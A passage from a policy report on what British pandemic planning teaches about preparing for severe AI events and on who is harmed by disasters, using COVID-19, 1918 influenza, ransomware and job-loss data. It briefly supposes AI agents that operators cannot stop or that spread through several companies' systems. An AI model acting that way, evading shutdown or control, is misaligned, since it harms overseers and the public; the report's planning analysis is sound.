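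Hallett argued that the cost of failing to prepare will "vastly" outweigh the money spent on preparing. This is probably right for pandemics, but the comparison is incomplete. It uses the full cost of a disaster that has already happened, whereas a future disaster may not happen, and preparation would prevent only part of the loss. For pandemics, officials can estimate the expected loss from history and use exercises to partly test how much of it their spending would prevent. For a severe AI event, they would have to guess both.

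### Countries that scored well

Ranking a risk highly does not prove that a country is ready for it, and scoring well on a direct measure of readiness did not guarantee a low death rate from COVID-19. The best-known such measure before the pandemic was the Global Health Security Index, which researchers at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019. They scored 195 countries on matters such as laboratories, disease reporting and emergency plans. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had higher death rates than many countries ranked far below them, including New Zealand, which came 35th.

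Early systematic comparisons seemed to confirm that preparedness scores were of little use. In a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful link between the scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

Other researchers objected that such comparisons are easily distorted. Wealthy countries tend to have high preparedness scores, but they also have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. Wealthy countries also record deaths more completely. If one country loses 200 people per 100,000 and records every death, while another loses 300 and records a quarter of them, official figures make the first country look more than twice as bad.

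Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both problems in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. They used excess deaths (those above the normal number, whatever the recorded cause) and adjusted for age. Countries with higher scores on the index then tended to do better. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, and richer countries may have done better for reasons other than preparedness. But their measure of deaths is better than official counts for comparing countries, so the claim that the index was worthless is too strong.

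Britain's second place may have reflected its great scientific strengths more than its overall readiness. The inquiry praised the quality and speed of Britain's scientific advice, and Britain was the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine. An index can count laboratories and published plans, but it is much harder to score in advance whether ministers will act on scientific advice. Designers of an index of readiness for AI emergencies will face the same difficulty, and they will have no past emergencies to check the scores against.

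### What carries over to AI

The most direct lesson is that spending on vaccines, tests and protective equipment for pandemics also reduces the harm from one kind of severe AI event, even if nobody can estimate how much AI adds to the danger. If somebody used AI to help create a dangerous pathogen, the country would need the same supplies as in a natural pandemic.

Disease surveillance has a clear equivalent for other AI emergencies. The government's Biothreats Radar collects public reports of biological incidents worldwide and shares them across departments. A similar system for AI would depend on companies noticing and reporting incidents quickly, but OpenAI took months to find or disclose most of its cases from the spring of 2026. In March 2020, information that was a week or two out of date badly misled Britain's ministers.

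Exercises are also useful for AI risks, and they could be quite simple. A hospital could switch off its AI tools for a day and see whether staff can still schedule operations and check prescriptions. An electricity company could practise taking control back from an AI agent. The results would also improve the risk assessment, because the most uncertain step in the event tree for loss of control was whether operators can stop an agent. But exercises do not help if nobody acts on the results. Hallett found that Britain had learned too little from its earlier exercises, and recommended that governments publish each exercise's findings within three months and an action plan within six.

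The lack of mass testing in 2020 shows why some capacity has to exist before an emergency. For AI, this might mean engineers who can run a payment system by hand, or a second supplier whose model can replace a faulty one. Such capacity looks wasteful in normal years, and companies have good commercial reasons to cut it. A bank that keeps a spare system pays the full cost, but when the main system fails, much of the benefit goes to other people.

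Governments can also agree some decisions in advance. The Cabinet Office has internal plans for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds at which it takes over the response. In an AI emergency, somebody may have to decide whether to shut down a model that thousands of organisations use. Like a lockdown, a shutdown would itself do harm. If hospitals and banks rely on the model, shutting it down might cause the disruption that ministers want to prevent. Officials did not assess the side effects of lockdown beforehand, but they still have time to assess those of a shutdown.

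The gap between the two disease scenarios suggests checking AI scenarios for a similar gap. Planners could easily write one scenario in which an AI system causes a brief local failure and another in which humanity loses control for good. If they prepared only for these, they might miss an event in between, such as an AI agent that spreads through several companies' systems for a month but that engineers can eventually remove.

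### Where the comparison fails

There have been three COVID-scale pandemics since 1889, enough to show that the annual chance of one is neither one in a million nor one in three. Severe AI events have no such record, and ten years without one rule out only annual risks above about 26 per cent.

Planners also know roughly what form a new disease can take. UKHSA did not think its method suited "an entirely hypothetical threat", so it gave no separate score to Disease X, the name for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, although the UK government does score it in the national register. The two approaches are compatible because UKHSA expects an unknown disease to behave much like one of its existing scenarios, and diseases spread by only a few routes. Nobody has a similarly short and reliable list of the ways an AI system could cause a national emergency.

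AI also differs from pandemics in a way that helps governments. Identifiable companies build the most capable AI systems, whereas most pandemics begin when a virus passes from an animal to a person somewhere unknown. A government could therefore require a company's model to pass a safety test before release. Prevention, which British planners neglected for pandemics, should be a larger part of preparing for AI. But officials may depend on these companies for information, and the companies have the most to lose from sharing it because they have secrets to protect and products to sell.

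AI also changes much faster than the diseases that planners worry about. British officials used expert advice from 2013 for their disease scenarios in 2014 and 2016, and kept similar figures in 2019. That was careless, though influenza was much the same kind of threat in 2019 as in 2013. A six-year-old assessment of AI would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. Even the biosecurity forecasts of 2025 quickly went out of date.

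Finally, an AI emergency may involve an adversary. Viruses mutate and can escape vaccines, but an attacker can study emergency plans, look for a hospital without a backup system, or wait for a public holiday when few engineers are at work. Hallett wanted governments to publish the lessons of their exercises so that others could learn from them, but this is harder to do when attackers could use the weaknesses those lessons reveal.

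Pandemics are therefore a useful guide to how a government can fail to prepare for a danger it has already recognised, but a poor guide to how likely severe AI events are. The commenter asked NIST to make rare disasters "a critical element" of its framework, and British officials had treated pandemics in much that way for over a decade. Britain still entered 2020 without a system for mass testing and tracing, because ranking pandemics high on the national list of risks had not obliged anyone to build one.

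## Who was harmed in past pandemics and disasters

The anonymous commenter told NIST that rare disasters hurt disadvantaged communities more than others, and gave COVID-19 as an example without figures. Researchers have since counted the pandemic's deaths by deprivation, education and ethnicity. Together with older work on the 1918 influenza and natural disasters, these counts provide enough evidence to test the claim once its meaning is clear.

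### What "disproportionate" means

A group might suffer a larger share of the harm than its share of the population. According to UKHSA's *COVID-19 confirmed deaths in England (to 31 December 2022)* (2023), the most deprived fifth of areas had 23 per cent of the deaths, only a little over a fifth. But deprived areas have younger populations, which lowered their share of deaths. If every area had the same mix of ages, the most deprived fifth's share would be about 30 per cent, which happens to match the poorest fifth's share of losses in the invented severe AI event.

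"Disproportionate" can also mean more than a group's usual share of harm. Poor people die younger than rich people even in ordinary years, so an event could kill far more poor people than rich people without being more unequal than usual.

Greater harm can also mean a bigger loss relative to what people have. If a flood destroys £2,000 of belongings, the loss equals a fifth of annual income for a family living on £10,000 and a fiftieth for a family on £100,000, but a damage estimate includes £2,000 for each.

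To rank a rare event against frequent harms, planners mainly need the comparison with usual harm. A ratio of ratios makes this comparison:

Ratio of ratios = (poor death rate ÷ rich death rate in the event) ÷ (poor death rate ÷ rich death rate in a normal year)

A result of 1 means the event was as unequal as ordinary death. A higher result means it was more unequal, and a lower result means it was less unequal.

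The ratio of ratios can be 1 even when a pandemic causes a higher rate of extra deaths among the poor than among the rich. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 rich people and 180 in every 10,000 poor people die in a normal year, and a pandemic raises both rates by 20 per cent, to 120 and 216. That is 20 extra deaths per 10,000 among the rich and 36 among the poor, and the difference between their death rates has grown from 80 to 96. But the poor still die at 1.8 times the rate of the rich, as they did before the pandemic, so the ratio of ratios is 1.

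In the University of Glasgow's *The Unequal Mortality Burden of COVID-19* (2020), Colin Angus of the University of Sheffield compared deaths in England from March to July 2020 with those of earlier years. The absolute gap between the most and least deprived areas was 30 per cent wider than in 2018, while the relative gap had hardly changed. Both figures are correct, but the pandemic sounds more unequal if only the first is reported. The absolute gap is a good reason to help deprived areas in a pandemic, though the relative gap is more useful for deciding whether pandemics deserve priority over other causes of death.

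### COVID-19 in England

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that from March to July 2020 the age-adjusted death rate from COVID-19 was 2.2 times as high in the most deprived tenth of areas as in the least deprived tenth. For deaths from all causes in the same months, the ratio was 1.9, but that includes COVID-19 deaths, so it is a poor guide to a normal year. A better baseline is 2019, when the ratio was 1.76 for men and 1.77 for women, according to the Health Foundation, a charity. The COVID-19 ratio was therefore about 1.25 times the 2019 ratio (2.2 ÷ 1.77).

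So COVID-19 deaths in England were slightly more unequal than ordinary deaths. In a country made up only of these two groups, equal in size and age, the poor group would have 64 per cent of ordinary deaths and 69 per cent of pandemic deaths. A government that ranked risks by deaths among the poor, rather than by total deaths, would move the pandemic above an ordinary cause of death only if their totals were already within about 7 per cent of each other. An adjustment this small would be negligible compared with the uncertainty about how likely a severe AI event is.

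Even if an event killed only poor people, their share of the deaths would rise from 64 to 100 per cent, a factor of only about 1.6.

The gaps between ethnic groups were much further from normal. *Factors associated with deaths due to COVID-19 versus other causes* (Bhaskaran, Bacon and colleagues, 2021) followed the health records of 17 million adults in England from February to November 2020. About 17,000 of them died of COVID-19 and 134,000 of other causes, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of death in the same population. They adjusted for age, sex and region. Because these deaths were rare, the odds ratios are very close to ratios of death rates.

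| Groups compared | Gap in COVID-19 deaths | Gap in other deaths | Ratio of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most and least deprived tenths of areas | 2.2 | 1.77 | about 1.25 |
| Black and white people | 2.20 | 0.88 | 2.5 |
| South Asian and white people | 2.33 | 0.78 | 3.0 |

(For deprivation, "other deaths" means deaths from all causes in 2019.) Black and South Asian people were less likely than white people of the same age to die of other causes, but more than twice as likely to die of COVID-19. Bhaskaran and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 mostly multiplied the risks people already faced, and that ethnicity was a striking exception.

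This is the best support for the commenter, who wrote about historically disadvantaged communities, not only the poor. It can also affect a ranking. If a minority is 3 per cent of the population and has the same gaps as Black people in the table, it accounts for about 2.7 per cent of ordinary deaths and 6.4 per cent of pandemic deaths. A pandemic would then count about 2.4 times as much in a ranking of harm to that minority as in a ranking for the whole country.

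The gaps in death rates shrank over time. UKHSA found that Black people died at 1.3 times the rate of white people in 2022, compared with 2.1 times over the pandemic as a whole. The gap between Asian and white people nearly disappeared. The ratio between the most and least deprived fifths fell less, from 2.2 to 1.85. These figures count everyone who died within 28 days of a positive test, including some people who died of something else, which probably made the 2022 gaps look more like the usual gaps in death rates.

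### COVID-19 in the United States

In *Mortality Rates by College Degree Before and During COVID-19* (2021), the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton compared death rates among Americans with and without a four-year college degree. They divided the population into 60 groups by age, sex and ethnicity, and calculated the ratio of the death rate without a degree to the rate with one. From 2019 to 2020, this ratio fell in more than half of the groups, though it changed little in most. Case and Deaton had expected the pandemic to widen the gap.

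The pattern had changed a year later, in 2021, when COVID-19 deaths were more unequal by education than deaths from all causes had been in 2019. *Accounting for the Widening Mortality Gap between American Adults* (Case and Deaton, 2023) covers people aged 25 to 84 through the end of 2021. In 2019, 908 of every 100,000 people without a degree died, compared with 462 of every 100,000 with one, a ratio of about 2. For COVID-19 deaths in 2021, the rates were 164 and 57, a ratio of 2.9, or about 1.5 times the 2019 ratio. This is probably partly because vaccines became widely available in 2021 and graduates were quicker to take them.

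The pandemic looks even more unequal when we count all extra deaths, not only those doctors attributed to the virus. Between 2019 and 2021, the death rate rose by 265 per 100,000 among people without a degree and by 66 among graduates, a ratio of 4 and a ratio of ratios of about 2. But some of the increase came from drug overdoses, which were already rising before the pandemic, so we can't attribute all of it to the virus.

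For American ethnic groups, the ratio of ratios can be calculated from the percentage rise in each group's deaths. If an event raises one group's deaths by 30 per cent and another's by 10 per cent, the ratio of ratios is 3, whatever their initial death rates. In *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Age-Specific All-Cause Mortality*, Faust, Renton and colleagues (2024) estimated how many people in each group would have died between March 2020 and April 2023 without the pandemic, and compared this with how many did die.

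| Group | Deaths above the expected number | Ratio of ratios, compared with white Americans |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 34% | 2.8 |
| Hispanic | 31% | 2.5 |
| Black | 20% | 1.6 |
| White | 12% | 1 |

The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of ethnicity, because deaths rose by the largest proportion among people aged 25 to 64, and white Americans are older on average than the other groups.

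A high ratio of ratios also doesn't always mean that a group ended up worse off than others. Before the pandemic, Hispanic Americans aged 65 and over had a death rate 28 per cent below that of white Americans of the same age. Faust and colleagues found that the gap narrowed during the pandemic, but the rate for Hispanic Americans was still 21 per cent lower.

Racial gaps in US death rates also narrowed as the pandemic went on. *Reductions in US life expectancy during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that COVID-19 death rates among working-age Black and Latino people were often three to five times the white rate in 2020, and roughly twice the white rate in 2021. *COVID-19 and All-Cause Mortality by Race, Ethnicity, and Age* (Luck, Elo and colleagues, 2023) finds that racial gaps in deaths from all causes had generally returned to pre-pandemic levels by March to December 2022. Luck and colleagues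 cite earlier work that attributed most of the narrowing between Black and white Americans to rising white deaths and the spread of the virus to rural areas.

A planner who wants a single measure of how unequally a pandemic harms people therefore has to specify which part of the pandemic it covers. For a disaster that lasts a week, a pandemic's first wave may be the better guide, because nobody would have time to reduce the inequality.

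### Rich countries and poor countries

The poorest people look like the main victims of COVID-19 within a single country, but not worldwide. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

| Countries by income | Share of excess deaths | Rough share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 9% |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 43% |
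| Upper-middle | 28% | 32% |
| High | 15% | 16% |

Lower-middle-income countries had the most excess deaths per head. India, which is one of them, accounted for almost a third of the world's excess deaths, though its government disputes the estimate. Low-income countries had about half as many excess deaths per head as rich ones. These figures are uncertain because many poor countries do not register most deaths, so the WHO had to model them.

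Age explains much of the pattern. Levin and colleagues estimated in 2022 that people infected with COVID-19 in developing countries were roughly twice as likely to die as people of the same age in rich countries. But developing countries have so many young people that the overall chance of dying after infection was about the same. So poverty made the disease more dangerous, even though a simple count of deaths doesn't show it.

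### The influenza of 1918

The 1918 influenza killed between 50 and 100 million people. *1918 pandemic morbidity* describes how researchers found that death rates differed by class, contrary to what many historians believed until about 2000. The evidence that illness also differed by class is much less clear. In nine American cities, poorer people were more likely to fall ill, but in five English cities researchers found no link between illness and crowded homes. According to the paper's full title, the first wave hit the poor and the second hit the rich. One possible reason is that people who fell ill in the first wave had some immunity to the second.

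Most studies of deaths found higher mortality among disadvantaged groups, but the size of the gap varied widely, and deaths did not always rise steadily with disadvantage. *Health disparities in past influenza pandemics* brings together eight of these studies. In Norway, death rates were 49 per cent higher in the most deprived social class than in the most advantaged. American cities with the most illiteracy had about 21 more excess deaths per 10,000 people than those with the least. In Chicago, deaths were lower in neighbourhoods where more people owned their homes, as one would expect, but also in neighbourhoods with more unemployment. Bengtsson and colleagues found the highest excess mortality among low-skilled workers, rather than among the unskilled workers one step below them.

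Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg pooled 46 estimates from the 1918 and 2009 pandemics in *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* (2021). The odds of a bad outcome were 1.4 times as high for people of the lowest social status as for those of the highest, with a likely range of 1.2 to 1.7. They looked for studies of the three other most recent influenza pandemics and found none. They also give no comparable figure for normal years. If the usual gap between the same groups was 1.4 or more, outcomes were no more unequal in the pandemics than in normal years.

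Differences between countries were far larger. In 2006 Murray and colleagues found that excess death rates in 1918–20 varied more than thirtyfold across countries, and that income per head explained a large part of the variation. They estimated that if a similar virus struck the world of 2004, 96 per cent of the deaths would be in developing countries. COVID-19 followed that pattern less closely, partly because it mainly killed old people, while the 1918 virus killed many young adults, who are numerous in poor countries.

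### Storms, floods and earthquakes

Natural disasters offer clearer evidence that poverty increases deaths. The economist Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths from them. Two earthquakes in early 2010 are an extreme example. Haiti's had a magnitude of 7.0 and killed at least 100,000 people. Chile's, six weeks later, was much more powerful, at 8.8, but killed about 500. Haiti's earthquake was deadlier partly because the fault was shallow and close to the capital, but Chile had also enforced strict building codes for decades.

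Deaths are only part of the harm. In *Unbreakable*, the World Bank (2016) estimated how disasters affect people's well-being as well as their assets in 117 countries, and the loss of well-being was greater in every country. According to the news site Rappler, disasters destroy about $327 billion of assets a year in total, but the damage to well-being is equivalent to losing about $520 billion of consumption. Poor families have few assets, but losing them may mean giving up medicine or schooling.

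How a government measures harm can change what it builds. In an example from the report, a city could put dikes and drains in a richer area or a poorer one. Protecting the poorer area would prevent less property damage but more loss of well-being. A risk register that scores economic damage in pounds would favour protecting the richer area.

The $520 billion figure depends on an assumption about how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one. Most of the storms and floods in the World Bank's total recur every few years, so the figure is evidence that disasters hurt the poor, but not that the rarest disasters hurt them more than frequent ones do.

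### A global food shock

Researchers have to rely on models to study disasters on a scale that nobody has experienced. Of these, they have studied famine after a nuclear war most closely. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities would send smoke into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. The smoke would spread around the world, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests.

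*Extinction of the human species* cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues expect much less smoke, and therefore a much smaller famine, and nobody can settle the disagreement by experiment.

In a milder food shock, poor people would suffer most, because rich countries can pay higher prices for grain and poor countries then go without. *The Russia–Ukraine war disproportionately threatens the nutrition security of developing countries* models a nine-month war and finds about 67 million more undernourished people worldwide, an increase of 30 per cent. The lower a country's income, the higher its rate of undernourishment.

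This pattern is less certain to hold after a full nuclear war. The cooling would be worst in the middle and high latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where many rich countries grow their food, and money would not help them much if exporters stopped selling. Australia and Argentina might cope better than Germany.

Arithmetic also limits how unequal the deaths can be when a catastrophe kills more than half of humanity. If 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people died, including everyone in the poorer half, a quarter of the richer half would also have died. The poorer half's death rate could therefore be at most 4 times the richer half's. If 90 per cent of all people died, it could be at most 1.25 times as high. In an extinction the ratio would be exactly 1, and dividing that by the English normal-year gap of 1.77 gives a ratio of ratios of 0.56. **The worst catastrophes are therefore bound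 to be more equal than ordinary death.** Giving priority to extinction risks requires an argument other than the one about fairness.

### How disasters come to hurt some groups more

The gaps usually come from several smaller differences that multiply. Suppose that poor people are 1.3 times as likely as rich people to catch a disease, that their worse health makes them 1.3 times as likely to become dangerously ill once infected, and that worse care makes them 1.3 times as likely to die once dangerously ill. Together, these differences make poor people 2.2 times as likely to die, which is the gap the ONS found in England.

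**Exposure** is whether the hazard reaches a group. In the United States, 65 per cent of graduates could work from home, compared with 30 per cent of other workers, according to research that Case and Deaton cite. Crowded housing and public transport also spread the virus. Bhaskaran and colleagues suspect that exposure explains most of the ethnic gaps in England, because those gaps changed in the months between the first and second waves, when people's jobs and contacts could have changed but their underlying health could not.

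**Susceptibility** is how badly the hazard hurts the people it reaches. Diabetes, obesity and lung disease are more common in poor areas, and they made COVID-19 more dangerous. McGowan and Bambra (2022), in *COVID-19 mortality and deprivation*, call the combination of a new disease and old inequalities a "syndemic". Of the 95 studies they reviewed, 86 found higher COVID-19 death rates in disadvantaged areas. Case and Deaton compared Americans with different levels of education and concluded that differences in the risk of dying once infected mattered more than differences in the risk of infection. This need not contradict the English finding, which concerns ethnicity, but it means that a measure that works for one disadvantaged group may do little for another.

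**Access to care** includes treatment for conditions unrelated to the emergency. Black Americans had the largest increase in deaths in 2020, and Luck and colleagues cite research that attributes nearly a third of that increase to causes other than COVID-19, such as heart disease and diabetes. Full hospitals may have turned some people away, and others may have been afraid to go. Doctors probably also failed to recognize some deaths as COVID-19. Governments did not plan for much of this. Mamelund, Shelley-Egan and Rogeberg (2019) noted in the protocol for their influenza review that pandemic plans did not aim to reduce social inequality, and that poorer people were not on the priority lists for vaccines. The COVID-19 inquiry found that Britain's plans defined vulnerability narrowly.

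Death counts show little about how well people recover. A family with savings or insurance can replace a flooded workshop in a month, while a family without either may have to sell its tools and stay poor for years. The World Bank estimates that disasters push 26 million people a year below an income of $1.90 a day. The Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery modelled a group of small island states and found that a stronger, faster and more inclusive recovery would cut their well-being losses by 59 per cent on average. If that is roughly right, governments can remove much of the unequal harm after a disaster, even if they did not predict it.

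Emergency measures can widen or narrow the gaps. Stay-at-home orders protected both the health and the wages of an accountant who could work from home, while a cleaner lost either the protection or the pay. School closures did more harm to children who had no computer or quiet place to work. But governments also gave people money. The US Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, which accounts for taxes and benefits, fell from 11.8 per cent in 2019 to 7.8 per cent in 2021, then rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022 after the payments ended.

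### Evidence on the other side

**Age often matters much more than income.** According to UKHSA, people in England aged 80 and over died of COVID-19 at about 32 times the rate of people in their fifties. The most deprived fifth died at 2.2 times the rate of the least deprived fifth. A rich 85-year-old was in far more danger than a poor 40-year-old, and a government that distributed vaccines by income alone would have let many more people die. The University of Manchester's *pandemic had greater impact on younger age group mortality in deprived areas* reports that people aged 85 and over lost about as many years of life in the richest areas as in the poorest.

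**Some researchers found less inequality than usual.** In Belgium, *Are we really all in this together?* compared death rates among people aged 25 to 64 during the first wave with the rates in normal times. Poorer and less educated people were still more likely to die, but on several measures the relative gap was slightly smaller than before. In Wales the gap seems to have grown, according to *Direct and indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality*. If the true ratio of ratios is not far above 1, we would expect some studies to find a ratio below 1 and others a ratio above it.

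**A few disasters made societies more equal.** In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that large falls in inequality have nearly always followed mass warfare, revolution, state collapse or plague. The Black Death of 1347–51 killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people. Labourers became scarce, so in much of western Europe their wages rose and landowners' incomes fell. In parts of eastern Europe, however, landlords responded by tying peasants more tightly to the land. A plague can kill more poor people than rich people and still leave the surviving poor better paid, so Scheidel's evidence does not contradict the claim about who dies. But that claim has to specify whether it concerns deaths or the distribution of income afterwards.

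**Frequent harms are unequal too.** This is the most serious problem for the argument that rare disasters should rank higher because their harm is unequal. Case and Deaton give American death rates per 100,000 people aged 25 to 84 for many separate causes, so we can compare COVID-19 with particular everyday dangers instead of with the average death.

| Cause of death | With a degree | Without a degree | Ratio |
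|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 2019 | 136 | 212 | 1.6 |
| Diabetes, 2019 | 13 | 33 | 2.5 |
| COVID-19, 2021 | 57 | 164 | 2.9 |
| Drugs, alcohol and suicide, 2019 | 29 | 95 | 3.3 |
| Transport accidents, 2019 | 6 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Chronic lung disease, 2019 | 16 | 55 | 3.4 |

The harm from COVID-19 was more unequal than the harm from cancer (a ratio of ratios of 1.8) and less unequal than the harm from transport accidents (0.9). An advocate of pandemic preparedness could accurately quote the first figure and an advocate of road safety the second, so anyone making the comparison has to say which harm would lose funding.

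Everyday gaps between countries can be much wider. The United Nations estimates that in 2019 a child born in a low-income country was about 14 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. Most of those children died of causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat, such as pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria. A government that set its priorities by how disproportionately each danger harms the world's poor would fund treatment for these diseases long before it prepared for another COVID-19.

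## Who would be harmed by severe AI events

No severe AI event has happened yet, so researchers cannot count victims as they did for COVID-19. Claims about who would suffer are based on data from smaller events, analogies with past disasters, or reasoning alone. The likely victims also depend on the kind of event. A long power cut would be most dangerous for sick people without backup power, while workers in rich countries are more likely than others to hold jobs that AI could automate.

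### Cyber attacks on essential services

The best data come from American hospitals. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its own computers until it pays the attacker. *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, studied 74 ransomware attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared the death rate of Medicare patients, most of them over 65, who were in hospital when an attack began with that of patients whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks. Patients who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, so the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals not under attack and subtracted the difference they found there.

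| Patients in hospital when the attack began | Rise in the hospital death rate |
|---|---|
| All patients | 21–36% |
| All patients, most disruptive attacks | 36–55% |
| Black patients | 62–73% |

Each range gives the results for two comparison groups. The published version of the paper puts the rise for all patients at 34–38 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

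The ratio of ratios between Black patients and all patients, calculated from the working paper's figures, is about 1.3 (1.62 ÷ 1.21, or 1.73 ÷ 1.36). That is close to the 1.25 for deprivation and COVID-19 deaths in England. This supports the commenter's claim, but it is a single result from one country. McGlave and colleagues also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days, so some of these patients may have been close to death already. Applying the result to an AI-enabled attack is an analogy, but a close one, because a missing scan does the same harm whether or not the attackers used AI to write the malware.

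In these attacks, the most disadvantaged places were not the most exposed. The appendix to Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay's published *Hacked to Pieces?* reports that only 7 per cent of the attacked hospitals were "critical access" hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, compared with 28 per cent of other hospitals in the same states. Criminals may have preferred larger hospitals because these could pay more. AI could make attacks easy enough that small hospitals become worth targeting, but this is an inference without data to support it.

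If ransomware disrupts a rural hospital, patients may have to travel a long way to another one. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* reports severe disruption at the rural hospitals that attackers hit. Much less is known about how well these hospitals recover. McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, describes a $2.4 million project that will be the first to study the long-term effects on rural hospitals and on "safety-net" hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients.

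Past attacks may also understate the harm a national attack would cause. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, without any detectable rise in deaths there. However, the American Hospital Association (2023) describes a month-long attack on four hospitals, during which two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients and longer waits. If attackers shut down most of a country's hospitals at once, few would be left to take in displaced patients. People who could afford private care or a flight abroad would have an advantage that the existing data cannot measure.

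The nearest analogy for an attack on the power grid is a storm. Hurricane Maria left much of Puerto Rico without electricity for months in 2017, and the rise in deaths was largest and lasted longest in the poorest municipalities. Damaged roads and homes also contributed to the deaths, so a power cut alone would probably do less harm.

The effects of a payment system failure are harder to predict. Some very poor people use only cash and might hardly notice. A family that receives its wages by phone and has no savings could run out of food within days. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a think tank, studied South Africa and warned that digital finance was bringing in poorer customers before it could protect them properly. Financial inclusion helps these families in normal years but exposes them to a danger they previously avoided.

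Cybersecurity differs widely between countries. *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reports that 77 per cent of the developing economies with the riskiest financial sectors have weak cybersecurity, compared with 12 per cent of high-income countries. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the developing economies were selected for their risky financial sectors. The article also reports that most banks in developing economies have plenty of capital, which helps them survive bad loans but does not restore lost records or reopen a payment network.

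Countries with weak national cybersecurity were already falling behind before the latest AI models. The World Bank's *From Fiction to Reality* finds that their cyber incidents roughly tripled between 2014 and 2023, while incidents doubled in countries with stronger protection. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to its Mythos model so that they could find and fix their own weaknesses, but most were large American technology companies and major financial institutions. FinDev Gateway (2026), which covers finance for poor people, doubted whether the benefits would reach small lenders and mobile money services in developing countries.

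### A pandemic begun with AI help

Most predictions about an AI-assisted pandemic are based on analogies with natural pandemics. Once a disease is spreading, its origin makes little difference to the people who catch it. Crowded homes, jobs that people cannot do remotely and poor health would again raise death rates in disadvantaged groups. In its Chronic Risks Analysis, the UK government likewise expects an outbreak of a new disease to be more dangerous for vulnerable people with existing health conditions.

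The analogy is weaker for exposure, because an attacker could choose where to start an outbreak. One that began at an international airport might first infect people who can afford to fly. This would probably protect the poor only briefly, since richer people could isolate themselves once they knew about the danger.

The distribution of harm between countries would depend more on the age of the victims. Young populations limited deaths from COVID-19 in the poorest countries, but they would not protect those countries against a disease that killed young adults, as the 1918 influenza did.

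If a disease is very deadly, death rates among infected people cannot differ much between rich and poor. If it kills half of the rich people who catch it, it can be at most twice as deadly for the poor, so most of the inequality would have to come from who catches it and who gets a vaccine. At the end of 2021, about a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters of people in rich countries. A country without its own vaccine factories would have good reason to expect similar delays in another pandemic.

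### Sudden job loss

Researchers have more data on jobs than on any other part of this subject, and the data do not clearly support the commenter's claim. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 14.2 per cent of jobs at risk of automation in high-income countries and 4.5 per cent in low- and middle-income countries. A World Bank and International Labour Organization (ILO) study of 135 countries finds the highest exposure in clerical and professional work, according to Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*. Many professionals earn more than the average worker.

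But low- and middle-income countries have about four-fifths of the world's workers, so more than half of the jobs at risk are there. Some exposed workers in rich countries also have less power or money than their colleagues. A 2025 ILO study put 9.6 per cent of women's jobs in high-income countries in the most exposed category, compared with 3.5 per cent of men's, largely because so many clerical workers are women.

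AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that employment has fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI since late 2022, while it has held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment. This evidence concerns gradual change, so using it to predict who would be harmed by a sudden collapse in employment assumes that AI would replace the same jobs, only faster.

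Recovery depends heavily on savings and benefits. If half of the jobs at risk disappeared within a year, 71 of every 1,000 workers would lose their jobs in a rich country and about 23 in a poor one. If benefits replaced 60 per cent of lost wages in the rich country and none in the poor one, the uncompensated loss per 1,000 workers would equal about 28 full wages in the rich country and 23 in the poor one. Benefits would therefore remove most of the difference between the two countries, and this doesn't account for poor families' smaller savings. These benefit rates are invented, but worldwide only about one in six unemployed people receives unemployment benefits.

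Savings are unequal within countries too. The UK government's analysis reports that between 2018 and 2020 the wealthiest tenth of British households held 43 per cent of the wealth and the poorer half held 9 per cent. It also warns that automation could reduce income tax receipts. If receipts fell suddenly, the government would have less money for benefits just as more people needed them, and people who depend on public services could suffer even if they had not lost a job.

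In developing countries, the harm may arrive before the benefits. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* explains that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while many of those whose work it could improve lack reliable internet access. Bengio and colleagues add that cheap automation could give rich countries less reason to send service work abroad. A call-centre worker in Manila could therefore lose their job because of a London company's decision, and would have no claim to British unemployment benefits.

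### Seizing or entrenching power

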